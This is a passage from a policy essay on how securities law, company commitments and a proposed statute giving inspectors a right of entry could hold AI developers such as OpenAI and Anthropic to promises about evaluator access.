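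Investors may soon have more power than critics to hold OpenAI and Anthropic to their statements, because both companies have been preparing to sell shares to the public. American securities law allows investors to sue over materially false statements, so a company risks a lawsuit if it tells them that evaluators have employee-like access and this is untrue. A listed company could also promise to report any refusal of access within a few days. But lawyers usually respond to this kind of liability by making statements vaguer, for example by saying only that the company "aims" to admit evaluators, which promises shareholders very little.

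All of these devices depend on the company's agreement, at least at the start. A statute could instead make consent to entry a condition of training or selling models above a threshold. Inspectors from a named agency would have a right to visit the premises, read safety records and interview staff, and refusal would be an offence. The penalty would have to exceed what a careless company gains by keeping inspectors out. Illinois' first fine of up to $1 million would probably fall far short of that for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The power to block the company's next model release might be enough. If the United States joined a treaty, Congress could extend the same consent to foreign inspectors. A company could show that it wants such a law by publishing a draft entry clause covering its own offices and data centres, and by lobbying for it under its own name.
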